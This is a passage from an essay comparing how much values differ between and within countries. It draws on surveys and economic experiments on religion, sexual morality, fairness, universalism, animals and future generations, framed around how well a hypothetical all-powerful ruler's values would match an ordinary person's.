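Researchers can also present the same facts as the overlap between two groups' answers. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculate this overlap from Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of the standard deviation. With bell-shaped distributions, the overlap is 92% for a d of 0.2, 80% for a d of 0.5, and 69% even for a d of 0.8, which psychologists call large.

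They applied this to 22 variables in the WVS, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes, for 86,272 people in 60 countries. Two countries overlapped by 84% on average, compared with 96% for two income groups and 97% for men and women. Inglehart and Welzel are therefore right that nationality divides people more than income or sex does, but on most subjects it doesn't divide them very much. The most extreme exception is sexual morality, on which Pakistan and the most permissive countries overlap by 6%.

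But two countries can overlap by 84% on each of many values and still overlap much less on all of them together. The average d between countries in this study was 0.39. If two countries differed by exactly that much on each of 22 unrelated values, the total distance between them would be 0.39 × √22, or about 1.8 standard deviations, because squared distances add up, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The overlap would then fall to 36%. Someone guessing which of the two countries a person came from would be right about 58% of the time after seeing one answer, and about 82% after seeing all 22. The true effect is presumably smaller because real values are correlated (a person's views on abortion and on divorce, for example).

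Over 100 unrelated values with r at 0.10 for each, the expected squared distance is still a tenth smaller between compatriots (180) than between people from anywhere (200). The difference becomes more dependable, because a random compatriot would now be closer to the nurse overall about 72% of the time instead of 52%. But most of the distance remains, so this does not support the idea that a compatriot would make a much better ruler.

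The harm from that distance depends on how the parts of a future combine. If they multiply, as Forethought suggests they may, small shortfalls compound quickly. A foreign ruler who got each of 22 features 95% right by the nurse's standards would give her about 32% of what she wanted. If a compatriot's shortfall on each feature were a tenth smaller, at 4.5%, she would get about 36%.

A nurse choosing a ruler would do better to go by his values than by his nationality. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) uses about 200 WVS questions to calculate the expected squared distance between two people in the same country, and how far it falls when the population is divided into groups. In the latest wave, dividing people by gender reduced the distance by an average of 1.3%, by ethnicity 3.4%, by political party 9% and by religion 13.4%. When an algorithm sorted people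 into two groups by their answers alone, the distance fell by 41.5%. The nurse would therefore learn about four times as much from knowing which of those two groups a ruler belonged to as from knowing his nationality, even if r were as high as 0.10.

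## Comparing views on religion, family and sex

Some subjects divide countries far more than basic values do. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) looked for these subjects in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*. In 2012 they surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all of them students, in 33 countries that hold about two-thirds of the world's population. They chose countries by population and economic size, so Africa, South Asia and Latin America are better represented than is usual in psychology, although the team found no partners in Nigeria, Pakistan or Iran.

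The questionnaire had 281 main questions, drawn from measures of nearly 50 different things. Saucier and colleagues calculated the between-country share, r, for each question. They dropped the small samples from Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands, averaged the scores for each group of questions, and then repeated the calculation with a correction for response style.

| Group of questions | Number of questions | Average r | Average r, corrected for response style |
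| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious practice and commitment | 5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Ethnonationalism (devotion to one's own people and its ancestors) | 4 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Everyday norms | 6 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Family values | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Moral foundations | 22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Individualism and collectivism | 16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Personality | 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
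| All questions | 281 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Countries differed most on how often people pray or study scripture in private and how often they go to services, which scored 0.39 each. Whether religion should play the most important role in civil affairs scored 0.33, and whether the father should be the head of the family scored 0.22. None of Schwartz's values scored above 0.20. Countries that agree fairly well about the importance of benevolence or security can therefore still be far apart on religion and the father's role in the family. But even for the two questions that scored 0.39, about three-fifths of the variation is among students in the same country.

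The ranking is based on students and might look different for their parents. Saucier and colleagues respond that representative samples from 62 nations gave similar results, with an r of 0.30 for the importance of God in a person's life and lower figures for other subjects. They also concede that the two top questions were the only ones with answers such as "never" or "once a week", which leave less room for interpretation than "very true of me". That may explain why those two came first, but it doesn't explain why the other religious questions also scored high.

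The results on everyday norms call for more caution because respondents described what people in their society do, such as whether a mother sleeps with her child well past its second birthday (0.30) or whether people fear witchcraft (0.23). Two Kenyans could give the same answer about witchcraft although only one of them believes in it. A large difference in these norms may also have little bearing on anyone's ideal future. For example, a ruler who grew up in a country where toddlers sleep alone probably won't require that everywhere.

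### Homosexuality, abortion, divorce and women's roles

For current figures on sex and family, the best source is a survey of more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report the results for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Respondents could call each of nine kinds of behaviour morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. These are the percentages who chose "unacceptable" ("wrong" in the American version) in nine of the countries:

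| Country | Homosexuality | Abortion | Divorce | Contraception | Married people having affairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 77 |
| Germany | 5 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 55 |
| Japan | 21 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 65 |
| Brazil | 28 | 73 | 21 | 18 | 77 |
| United States | 39 | 47 | 23 | 8 | 90 |
| India | 59 | 67 | 65 | 48 | 77 |
| Turkey | 80 | 51 | 17 | 18 | 92 |
| Indonesia | 93 | 93 | 45 | 28 | 92 |
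| Nigeria | 96 | 86 | 55 | 47 | 83 |

We can calculate r from such percentages by counting each person as either calling the behaviour unacceptable or not, and giving all 25 countries equal weight. The result is 0.33 for homosexuality, 0.26 for abortion, 0.16 for divorce, 0.15 for contraception and 0.06 for affairs. Countries therefore differ about as much on homosexuality as the students did on religious practice, and they differ as little on affairs as on Schwartz's values. Two people picked at random from these countries would disagree about whether homosexuality is unacceptable 46% of the time, while two people from the same country would still disagree 31% of the time.

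How countries rank from strict to permissive also depends on the issue. Turks are far more likely than Brazilians to condemn homosexuality but far less likely to condemn abortion. Americans object to affairs more than Nigerians do.

Some gaps within countries are as wide as those between them. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats call homosexuality wrong, shares similar to those in India and Japan, respectively. In Greece, 40% of men and 20% of women object to homosexuality, according to Evans and colleagues. Views also differ among people who share a religion. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims call abortion unacceptable, compared with only a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the figure is 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden.

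These views change over time. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who object to divorce fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya and rose from 53% to 65% in India. World Values Survey answers suggest that countries have moved further apart on such subjects since 1981.

The students' answers showed large differences on women's roles, with an r of 0.27 for whether men and women have different parts to play in society. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* draws on interviews with more than 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries between 2008 and 2012. In the typical Southeast Asian country, 93% said a wife must always obey her husband, compared with 43% in Southern and Eastern Europe. In Turkey, 88% thought sons and daughters should inherit equally, compared with 15% in Tunisia. The law requires unequal inheritance in Tunisia but not in Turkey, so some respondents may simply have been endorsing what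 they were used to.

### Demands on oneself and demands on everyone

Many of these disagreements would matter much less if people could live by their own rules. A man who wants to pray every day, marry within his faith and raise his children in it is making a *personal demand*, which a tolerant ruler of any belief can satisfy. If he wants everyone to worship God correctly, he is making a *universal demand*, and every city of unbelievers makes the future worse by his standards, however far away it is.

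Survey questions often don't separate people's personal values from their views on what rules everyone should live under. For example, a person who calls divorce unacceptable can still want it to be legal. The student survey asked about both, and the answers to both kinds of question differed strongly between countries. Trying to carry one's religion into all other dealings in life, which is mostly a personal matter, had an r of 0.36, about the same as the 0.33 for giving religion the most important role in civil affairs.

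Questions about the law come closer to separating them. Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, asked people in 35 countries how much influence the main local scripture or religious teaching should have on national law. The share who wanted a great deal or a fair amount of influence was 95% in Bangladesh, 87% in Indonesia, 81% in India, 49% in the United States, 22% in Germany and 10% in Sweden.

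But a Buddhist who wants Buddhist teachings to influence the law may just want kinder laws, so the survey included a follow-up question about which should win when scripture and the will of the people conflict. In Sri Lanka, 61% wanted Buddhist teachings to have influence, but only 17% of adults wanted them to override the will of the people. In Bangladesh, 77% wanted the Quran to override it, compared with 17% in Turkey. By this stricter test, wanting to impose religion on unwilling fellow citizens is common in a few of the countries and a minority position in most.

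People in the same country also disagree about how much scripture should influence the law. Among Israeli Jews, 52% of the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) and Dati (religious) groups want it to have a great deal of influence, compared with 2% of secular Jews. Among Americans, 40% of those who pray daily want this for the Bible, compared with 9% of those who don't. But national background sometimes matters more than personal faith. In Colombia, 41% of people with no religion want the Bible to have a great deal of influence, compared with only 16% of Christians in Spain.

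Some people want religious law to bind only their own community. About nine in ten Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia told Silver and colleagues that sharia, or Islamic law, should be the official law for Muslims. In Turkey 32% agreed and 48% were strongly opposed. That survey didn't cover applying sharia to other people, but the 2008–2012 interviews did, and in most places its supporters wanted it for Muslims only. In Egypt, however, 55% of all Muslims wanted it to apply to people of every faith. Pakistan was more typical. Pew Research Center's *New Pew Research Study Examines Social and Political Attitudes of Muslims Worldwide* reports that 84% of Pakistani Muslims wanted sharia as official law, mostly for Muslims only. Three-quarters thought non-Muslims in Pakistan were very free to practise their religion, and 96% of those called that a good thing.

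Even a law that applies only to Muslims is more than a personal demand, because it binds Muslims who would rather live differently. How much this matters depends on whether they can leave. Pew Research Center found that, among supporters of sharia, the typical share who favoured the death penalty for abandoning Islam was 76% in South Asia and 56% in the Middle East and North Africa, but between 13% and 27% in Southeast Asia, Central Asia, and Southern and Eastern Europe. A world of self-governing communities could satisfy a group that lets its members leave. Satisfying a group that doesn't would be harder, because someone would have to decide between the community and the member who wants to leave.

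Questions about the law probably understate how many people have universal ideals. The answers show whom people are willing to compel, but not what they would like others to believe or do freely. In all but a handful of the 39 countries, most Muslims said that Islam is the one true faith that leads to heaven. A Pakistani who is glad that his Christian neighbours can worship freely might still, if he could choose any future, choose one in which they had all freely converted to Islam, but none of the surveys covered here included that question.

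Secular people also make demands about the rules everyone lives under. In Sweden, 67% of adults want the Bible to have no influence at all on the law, as do 66% in France. Somebody who thinks women should be equal everywhere will not be content with equality in her own marriage if people in the next town teach wives to obey.

### What each ruler's future would lack

Neither a secular ruler nor a devout one would share the religious habits of most people. *Religious centrality across 22 countries* found that, of more than 200,000 people surveyed, 32% attend religious services at least once a week and 37% never do.

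Suppose the secular ruler lets people worship as they like and fills many planets with happy people, few of whom worship. A devout woman whose religious wishes concern only her own life would lose almost nothing, because she would still have her temple, her family and neighbours who share her faith. But if she wants humanity to honour God, most of what she values would be missing from nearly every planet, though nobody would be suffering. She might even prefer a much smaller future with more prayer. Some believers would be less troubled because they care most about an afterlife that no ruler controls. But if they think people must believe to reach it, they could see a comfortable secular civilisation as an enormous disaster.

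Abortion could make the loss worse, because people who regard it as killing would see serious wrongs in a future that permits it, as well as missing goods. Better contraception might help, since it would prevent most unwanted pregnancies, and at least two-thirds of adults in nearly all of the 25 countries have no moral objection to it. It is harder to think of a technology that would resolve the disagreement about homosexuality.

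A devout ruler whose religious demands applied only to himself would let secular people have most of what they want from their own lives, though they might regret how much of the universe he set aside for worship. If he enforced his faith on everyone, they would lose far more. Gay people could not marry, daughters might inherit less than sons, and people who stopped believing could not say so. Such a future could fail to give people even a decent life, let alone their ideal one. A secular ruler who banned religion would do the same to believers.

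Devout people of other faiths would also have reason to fear a ruler who wants to impose his religion. In Nigeria, 59% of Muslims want the Quran to have a great deal of influence on the law, compared with 17% of Christians. A Nigerian Christian might well get more of what she values under a tolerant atheist than under a Muslim ruler who prays as often as she does and wants everyone to pray the way he does.

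## Comparing views on fair shares

A tolerant ruler can please most believers at once, because one family's temple takes nothing away from another's. Dividing a surplus is harder, because a planet given to one person can't be given to anyone else. Even a ruler who leaves everyone free to live as they like has to decide who gets how much. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers this topic, but people can agree with a sentence about income without giving up any money. Economists therefore give people real money and record how they divide it.

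### Three games with money

In the *ultimatum game*, two anonymous players have, say, $100 to divide. The first proposes a split. If the second accepts, each takes their share, and if the second refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the first player offers $20. A second player who refuses gives up $20 to stop the first from getting $80. Somebody who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, and a selfish first player who expected this would offer $1.

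In the *dictator game*, the first player divides the $100 and the second cannot refuse the split, so anything the first gives away is a gift.

The *third-party punishment game* adds an onlooker, who has $50 and can spend $10 of it to take $30 away from the first player. If the first player keeps $90 and gives $10, and the onlooker punishes him, the first player ends up with $60, the second with $10 and the onlooker with $40. The onlooker gains nothing, so spending the $10 shows that he minds unfairness to somebody else.

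A ruler with total control is in the position of the dictator in a dictator game, whose offer the other player cannot refuse. Offers in the ultimatum game reflect both generosity and fear of refusal, and people often refuse unfair treatment in ordinary life too. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness*, mention workers who put in less effort after a pay cut they think unfair, and people who protest together against injustice. A ruler with loyal armies and machines that do all the work has little reason to fear either.

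### Offers in small-scale societies

For years, nearly everyone who played these games was a university student. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues wanted to know whether the results reflected human nature or just the habits of students. Twelve field researchers took the games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. The team published its first results in 2001. *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account.

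In industrial countries, the average ultimatum offer is about 44%. In the 15 societies, it ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Refusals differed just as much. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21 offers, although most were low. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. In those societies, a large gift that nobody asked for puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and the giver may demand repayment at a bad time.

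No society behaved as pure self-interest would predict. Two features of a society helped to predict how generous its members were: how much they bought and sold in markets, and how much they gained in daily life by cooperating with people outside the family. Nobody in Lamalera can catch a whale alone, and the village has detailed rules for sharing one out, while a Machiguenga family can do almost everything for itself. Individual traits such as wealth, age and sex didn't consistently predict anything. (This doesn't mean that people in the same society all played alike, only that these traits did not explain the differences between them.)

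In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) report their second round of all three games, again in 15 populations, some of them new. This time they measured involvement in markets by the share of calories that people buy rather than grow, hunt or gather. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47%. Their model compares a society that buys none of its food and has a local religion with one that buys all its food and follows Christianity or Islam. It predicts that people in the second will give about 23 percentage points more in the dictator game, 20 more in the ultimatum game and 11 more in the third-party game. The link with religion did not show up in every measure. Community size predicted punishment instead, and people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish low offers. One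 explanation is that large communities need another way to keep people in line because, unlike villagers, their members don't all know who is mean.

If a ruler divided the world's resources as the average player in these populations divided the stake, he would keep between 53% and 74%. The players were dividing about a day's wage with one other person, usually from their own community, so this isn't a forecast. But it suggests that a ruler could keep a large part of the surplus out of self-interest before considering what would be fair.

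Critics point out that the samples were small, with only 21 pairs of Machiguenga, and that a correlation across 15 societies can change a good deal if the results for one or two of them change. In the first round, the researchers also ranked the societies' involvement in markets by their own judgement, and they didn't all run the games in the same way. The second round was partly a reply to these complaints. The team used one set of instructions everywhere, measured involvement in markets by counting calories instead of ranking societies, and again found the link with markets. The second round still had only 15 populations, and it could not show whether markets make people fairer or whether fair people find it easier to trade.

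Players may also be following whichever local custom a game brings to mind, rather than showing a general taste for fairness. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognised a game about paying into a common pot as *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. Henrich and colleagues largely accept this point. They conclude that play often reflects patterns of everyday life, and they take this as evidence that customs shape people's sense of fairness. I expect most anthropologists would accept that reply, but it is less helpful for predicting a future decided by one actor, because no society has a custom for dividing a galaxy.

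### Two workers and six dollars

All three games mix fairness with self-interest, because at least one decision-maker has money to lose. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which hold about 80% of the world's population, to divide money between two other people. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their working paper, *Fairness Across the World*, in September 2026.

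The decision was part of the 2018 Gallup World Poll, which interviewed a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country. Each participant heard about two real workers who had done a job online. One was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, apart from a small fee for taking part. An early presentation by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) lists the choices: leave the earnings at $6 and $0, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. A computer assigned every participant at random to one of three conditions:

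- **Luck:** a lottery had decided who would get the $6.
- **Merit:** the more productive worker would get the $6.
- **Cost:** a lottery had decided, but half of any money taken from the winner would disappear on the way to the loser. To make the two equal, a participant had to take $4 so that $2 arrived, which left each worker with $2.

The researchers measured the remaining inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. It is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for equal pay. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) reports an average of 0.366 in the luck condition and 0.678 in the merit condition, an increase of 85%. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) points out that this does not mean 85% of people supported unequal pay. In the cost condition, the average was about 0.42, only 14%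 higher than in the luck condition.

The small effect of cost is surprising, because equal pay in that condition destroyed a third of the workers' combined earnings. A ruler who defended inequality by saying that it makes the total larger would probably persuade fewer people than one who said that the rich had earned their money. The argument about the total might persuade more people in some countries than in others. *Attitudes to inequality*, a review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) of their own research, reports that in about a third of the 60 countries, people accepted more inequality when redistribution was costly.

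### Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of what is fair. An *egalitarian* thinks inequality is unfair whether it results from luck or performance. A *meritocrat* accepts inequality from performance but not from luck. A *libertarian* accepts both, as long as the procedure was fair. These labels describe views about dividing earnings, so a libertarian in this sense need not want a small state.

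The review also expresses the three views as formulas. Suppose two people together earn X. The first produces an amount a₁ and sells it at a price p₁ that she can't control, and the second produces a₂ and sells it at p₂. The first person's fair share is then:

- egalitarian: X ÷ 2
- meritocratic: X × a₁ ÷ (a₁ + a₂)
- libertarian: X × a₁p₁ ÷ (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂), which is simply what she earned

Two farmers, Amina and Boris, grow beans of the same quality. Amina grows 30 sacks and Boris grows 10. A food company happens to open next door to Boris and pays him $9 a sack, while Amina gets $1 a sack. Together they have $120. An egalitarian would give them $60 each. A meritocrat would give Amina $90 and Boris $30, because she grew three-quarters of the beans. A libertarian would leave Amina with $30 and Boris with $90.

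Each participant in the 60 countries saw only one condition, so we can't tell from the results which view any particular person holds. Instead, the researchers worked out the shares by comparing groups. They counted the share who equalised pay even under merit as egalitarian, the share who accepted inequality even under luck as libertarian, and the remainder as meritocratic. Worldwide, Rutar gives the shares as 37% meritocratic, 37% libertarian and 27% egalitarian (the total is 101% because of rounding). Two people picked at random from this population would hold different views about two-thirds of the time.

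Countries differ mainly over whether inequality due to luck is fair. Meritocrats make up 70% of people in Canada, 68% in Australia and 65% in Italy, while libertarians make up 71% in China, 64% in Vietnam and 63% in Uganda. Even so, two people picked at random from Canada, or from China, would disagree about what is fair more than 40% of the time.

Norwegians accepted luck-based inequality less than any other nation, and the Chinese accepted it most. Bertil Tungodden, one of the four economists who ran the study, still calls Norway a meritocratic country in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, and remarks that few Norwegian fans complain about what star athletes earn. An earlier experiment by the same group found similar shares of meritocrats in Norway and the United States. The main difference was that Norway had more egalitarians and the United States more libertarians.

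The Chinese result is harder to interpret. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest that Chinese participants may be reluctant to interfere when real money is involved. In their experiment with students at elite universities, the Chinese left the workers' pay alone more often than the French did, even when it was already fairly equal. Once the researchers excluded people who left the pay alone, the remaining Chinese students did treat merit and luck differently. This is suggestive, but excluding people who never redistribute also removes the real libertarians from the sample.

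*Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a survey that supports the same conclusion. People in China called hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and they supported government redistribution about as strongly as Germans did. Tungodden also notes that "luck" means different things across cultures, since people in some cultures believe everything happens for a reason. The figure of 71% therefore probably overstates how many Chinese people think luck-based inequality is fair, but a real difference from Norway still seems likely. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway could divide a reward between two children. The Norwegians were far more inclined to give the children equal shares.

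### How each ruler would divide a surplus

Suppose machines produce 900 planets' worth of goods beyond what anybody needs, and three people hope to receive some of them. An engineer designed the machines. An heir owns them through shares his grandmother bought. A nurse neither designed nor owns them, but she would like some planets for her towns and families.

An egalitarian ruler gives each of them 300. Meritocrats object that the engineer gets the same share as two people who contributed nothing to the machines. Libertarians object that the heir lost two-thirds of his property though he broke no rule.

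A meritocratic ruler who credits the engineer with the whole surplus gives her all 900. Egalitarians say that her talent for engineering is no reason to leave the nurse with nothing. Libertarians object again on the heir's behalf, and may add that no fortune is safe if a ruler can reconsider who deserved it.

Under a libertarian ruler, the heir keeps everything. Egalitarians and meritocrats, who together make up nearly two-thirds of the world's people, would both say that he was merely lucky. But if the ruler gave in and asked them what to do with the 900 planets, the egalitarians would want to divide them equally and the meritocrats would want to give them to the engineer.

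Meritocrats would also disagree among themselves. Some disagreements would be about facts, such as whether the engineer really designed the machines or took credit for someone else's work. Others would be about what counts as merit. NHH's *The Talent Paradox* (2026) reports that Americans accept inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, even after the researchers adjusted for beliefs about how much control people have over each. But a meritocrat who considers talent a form of luck, because nobody chooses to be born with it, would give the engineer much less.

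People might agree more easily on how to divide a surplus that nobody owns. Almås and colleagues point out that when nobody has done anything to earn the money, all three views recommend equal shares. If machines eventually did all the work, including the design of new machines, the meritocratic formula would not determine anyone's share, because everyone's contribution would be zero. Meritocrats might then accept equal shares, or they might want to keep rewarding people for what they did before the machines took over. For libertarians, the division would still depend on who owned the machines.

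The ruler's own history could affect which view he takes. The same review describes an experiment in which people who had just lost a contest gave more to losers in similar situations, and another study in which a spell of unemployment made people less willing to accept that others had earned more. Someone who has just gained control of everything has presumably had neither experience recently, and may find it easy to believe that winners deserve what they have.

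How much the nurse loses under each ruler depends partly on whether her values are linear. If they are, and the others don't happen to build towns too, 300 planets give her a third of the value she would get from all 900, and having no planets gives her nothing. She may also care about the division itself. If she thinks large gaps are wrong however rich everyone is, she will consider the future worse if the heir has all 900 planets, even if she has no use for them.

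The experiment can't show how many people think like that. The losing worker received almost nothing, so a participant who chose $3 each may have objected to the gap or just wanted nobody to end up with so little. A ruler could satisfy the second wish, but not the first, by making everyone rich. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to run a much more expensive experiment, offering a choice such as $6 million for one worker and $1 million for the other.

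## Comparing who and what counts morally: strangers, animals, future people and machines

In the fairness experiment, the person dividing the money knew neither of the two workers. Most people divide differently when one of them is a sister or a friend. A ruler with total control would also decide what happens to animals, people born long after his death and perhaps machines that can feel, and none of them would have a say.

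### Relatives and strangers

Universalism here means treating strangers as generously as members of one's own group, which is narrower than Schwartz's value of the same name. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured it through the Gallup World Poll, surveying 63,788 people in 60 countries that hold 85% of the world's population. Respondents imagined having earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living.

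In two of the questions, respondents divided the money between a member of their own group and a random stranger from their country. The group member could be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or the same ethnic background, and a computer picked two of these five for each respondent. In the last question, respondents chose between a random stranger from their country and a random person from anywhere in the world.

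The score is the percentage that goes to the more distant person. Say Maria gives a relative $700 and a stranger $300, then a neighbour $600 and a stranger $400. Her domestic score is the average of 30 and 40, or 35. She then gives $550 to a compatriot and $450 to a person from anywhere in the world, so her foreign score is 45. Her overall score is 40, the average of 35 and 45. Someone who always splits the money equally scores 50, and someone who always gives everything to the closer person scores 0.

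Country averages range from about 25 in China, Israel and India to about 45 in Ethiopia. Individuals vary much more. Worldwide, about 27% of people split the money equally and 6% gave it all to their own side. Differences between countries account for 8.4% of the variation, about the same as for Schwartz's values. Cappelen and his colleagues warn that some of the variation among individuals may be measurement error, which would make the true share between countries higher.

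Older people favour their own side more, with an 80-year-old scoring about 4.7 points lower than a 20-year-old in the same country. Religious people score 1.2 points lower than non-religious people. Democratic countries score higher than undemocratic ones with similar incomes (a correlation of 0.42), and people who have spent more of their lives under democracy also score somewhat higher. That last result is shaky because it is not statistically significant without a correction the researchers made, which reversed the answers of the 6.8% of respondents who seemed to have mixed up the two recipients.

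Richer countries score slightly lower on average than poorer ones for generosity to strangers, and in poorer countries graduates score lower than people without degrees.

Most people don't seem to regard this favouritism as a weakness. Half of the respondents were asked what would be morally right, and they gave their own side about 63%, almost exactly as much as the others did. A ruler with typical views would therefore probably favour his own people in his ideal future too, and think it right to do so.

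How far the ruler would favor his own group depends on whether his values are linear, meaning that each extra planet adds as much value as the last. Cappelen and colleagues show that if a 10% rise in someone's income always does the same amount of good, however rich they are, the way a person splits the money reveals how much weight they give each side. A respondent who gives 63% to their own side then weighs its members about 1.7 times as heavily as strangers (63 ÷ 37). A ruler with the same weights but linear values would think a planet always does about 1.7 times as much good in his own group's hands, so even this fairly mild preference would lead him to give his group every planet and leave strangers with nothing.

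### The moral circle and the animals in it

A person's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests they think count morally. In 2016, the psychologist Charlie Crimston and three colleagues introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale to measure its size. Respondents place 30 entities on a picture of nested circles, three from each of ten groups. The groups range from family and friends to outsiders, villains, animals, plants and the environment. Each entity, such as a chicken, scores 3 points in the inner circle of moral concern, 2 in the outer circle, 1 in the fringes and 0 outside the boundary, so the total can range from 0 to 90.

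Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries (*Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, 2022). The average score was 46, with a standard deviation of 13, and only about 4% of the variation was between countries. People who trusted others more had larger moral circles than less trusting people in the same country, but countries with more trust did not have larger circles on average.

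The 4% is hard to interpret. The participants were mostly students, with an average age under 22, and the total score doesn't show whom a person includes. Since 18 of the 30 entities are human, someone who puts every human, even villains, in the inner circle and everything else outside scores 54 points, which is well above average, despite having no moral concern for any animal. Countries could therefore differ a lot on animals and still have similar totals. The scale also doesn't measure how many animals a respondent would trade for a human life. A chicken on the fringes scores one point whether that number is a thousand or no number would be enough.

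Questions about animals alone show large differences. *Perceptions of Farm Animal Sentience and Suffering* (Mata, Jaeger and Domingues, 2022) used online surveys of roughly 1,000 people each in Brazil, Russia, India, China and the United States. Faunalytics, the research group that collected the data, reports in its summary, *Animal Sentience And Suffering*, that 79% of Brazilian but only 34% of Chinese respondents agreed that animals used for food feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. The FST between Brazil and China on this question is 0.21, nearly as large as the FST between the United States and Egypt across the whole World Values Survey, although Brazil and China are the two extremes among the five countries.

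Other questions produce near-agreement. The Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) describes a survey of 1,057 people in 67 countries. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, over 90% of them believed at least somewhat that animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. This is compatible with the Chinese result, because someone can believe that a pig has emotions without believing that its pain is like a human's. Discover Magazine's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?* reports on interviews in 15 countries, in which most people said that animals feel but fewer said that they think. One of the researchers suggests that this distinction helps people justify using animals for food, medicine or entertainment.

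It matters whether these disagreements are about facts or about ends. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* supports the more hopeful answer, that they are about facts. In its survey of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, the moral standing people gave an entity depended most, in every country, on how much they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. If people everywhere use roughly the same test, better evidence about what chickens feel could bring Brazilians and Chinese closer to agreement.

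The experiments in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* were less encouraging, because people gave humans more moral protection than animals even when the animals had greater mental capacities or the humans could not suffer at all. The simplest explanation is that many people value humans for being human. Both findings could be right if the capacity to feel decides whether a being counts and species affects how much. In that case, a ruler could agree with other people about what a chicken feels and still disagree with them about how many chickens are worth one person.

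### People who are not born yet

Most people say they care about future generations when asked. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys that asked 109,513 people in 34 European countries, from 2009 to 2011, whether their society should reform for the sake of future generations, even if this required "some sacrifices" in the present. More than 70% agreed in every country except Lithuania, where a smaller majority did, and Latvia, where 48% did. Agreement was almost unrelated to whether people were on the political left or right.

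But two other European surveys, from 1988 and 2008, found that between 25% and 79% of people wanted to protect the environment for future generations. In one, the interviewer noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, and in the other, people ticked reasons on a list. Many who agree when someone raises the subject may not think of it otherwise. Agreement with "some sacrifices" also doesn't show how large a sacrifice people mean, or whether they are thinking of their grandchildren or of people in the year 5000.

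There is less evidence from outside Europe. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, surveyed representative samples in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living to help them. But many opposed policies to limit global warming or reduce the national debt, in significant part because they doubted that government action would work. Weak support for such policies can therefore come from doubts about government rather than indifference to future people. People were more willing to make sacrifices if they expected future generations to be better off than themselves. This is surprising, since charity usually goes to those who are worse off, but the optimists also had more trust in institutions and more confidence in the policies.

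People give less generous answers about future generations when the question involves a trade-off. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households and found that people put a lower priority on saving future lives than present ones. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 people different versions of such questions, and the apparent weight they gave future lives varied dramatically between versions. A person may choose a programme that saves lives today because the future one might fail, or because someone might find a cure in the meantime, without thinking that future people matter less. Still, part of the lower priority may reflect less concern for future people. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* reports an experiment in which concern for later generations fell the further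 in the future they were.

Even a small annual discount becomes very large over long periods. If a ruler counts people 1% less for each year between them and him, someone living a century from now has a little over a third of the weight of someone alive today, and someone living a thousand years from now has about 1/23,000 of it. He might use up in a few centuries resources that the nurse would have saved for a million years.

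Caring about future people is also different from wanting there to be more of them. The nurse wants to fill planets with families, but it isn't clear that most people would. Fairbrother's team mention a 2010 international survey in which most respondents agreed that the Earth cannot support population growth at its present rate. They also found that people tend to assume a larger population means a worse life for each person. That assumption could well be false for a civilisation with billions of empty planets, so we can learn little from these answers about how many people respondents would want if everyone could live well.

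### Machines that might feel

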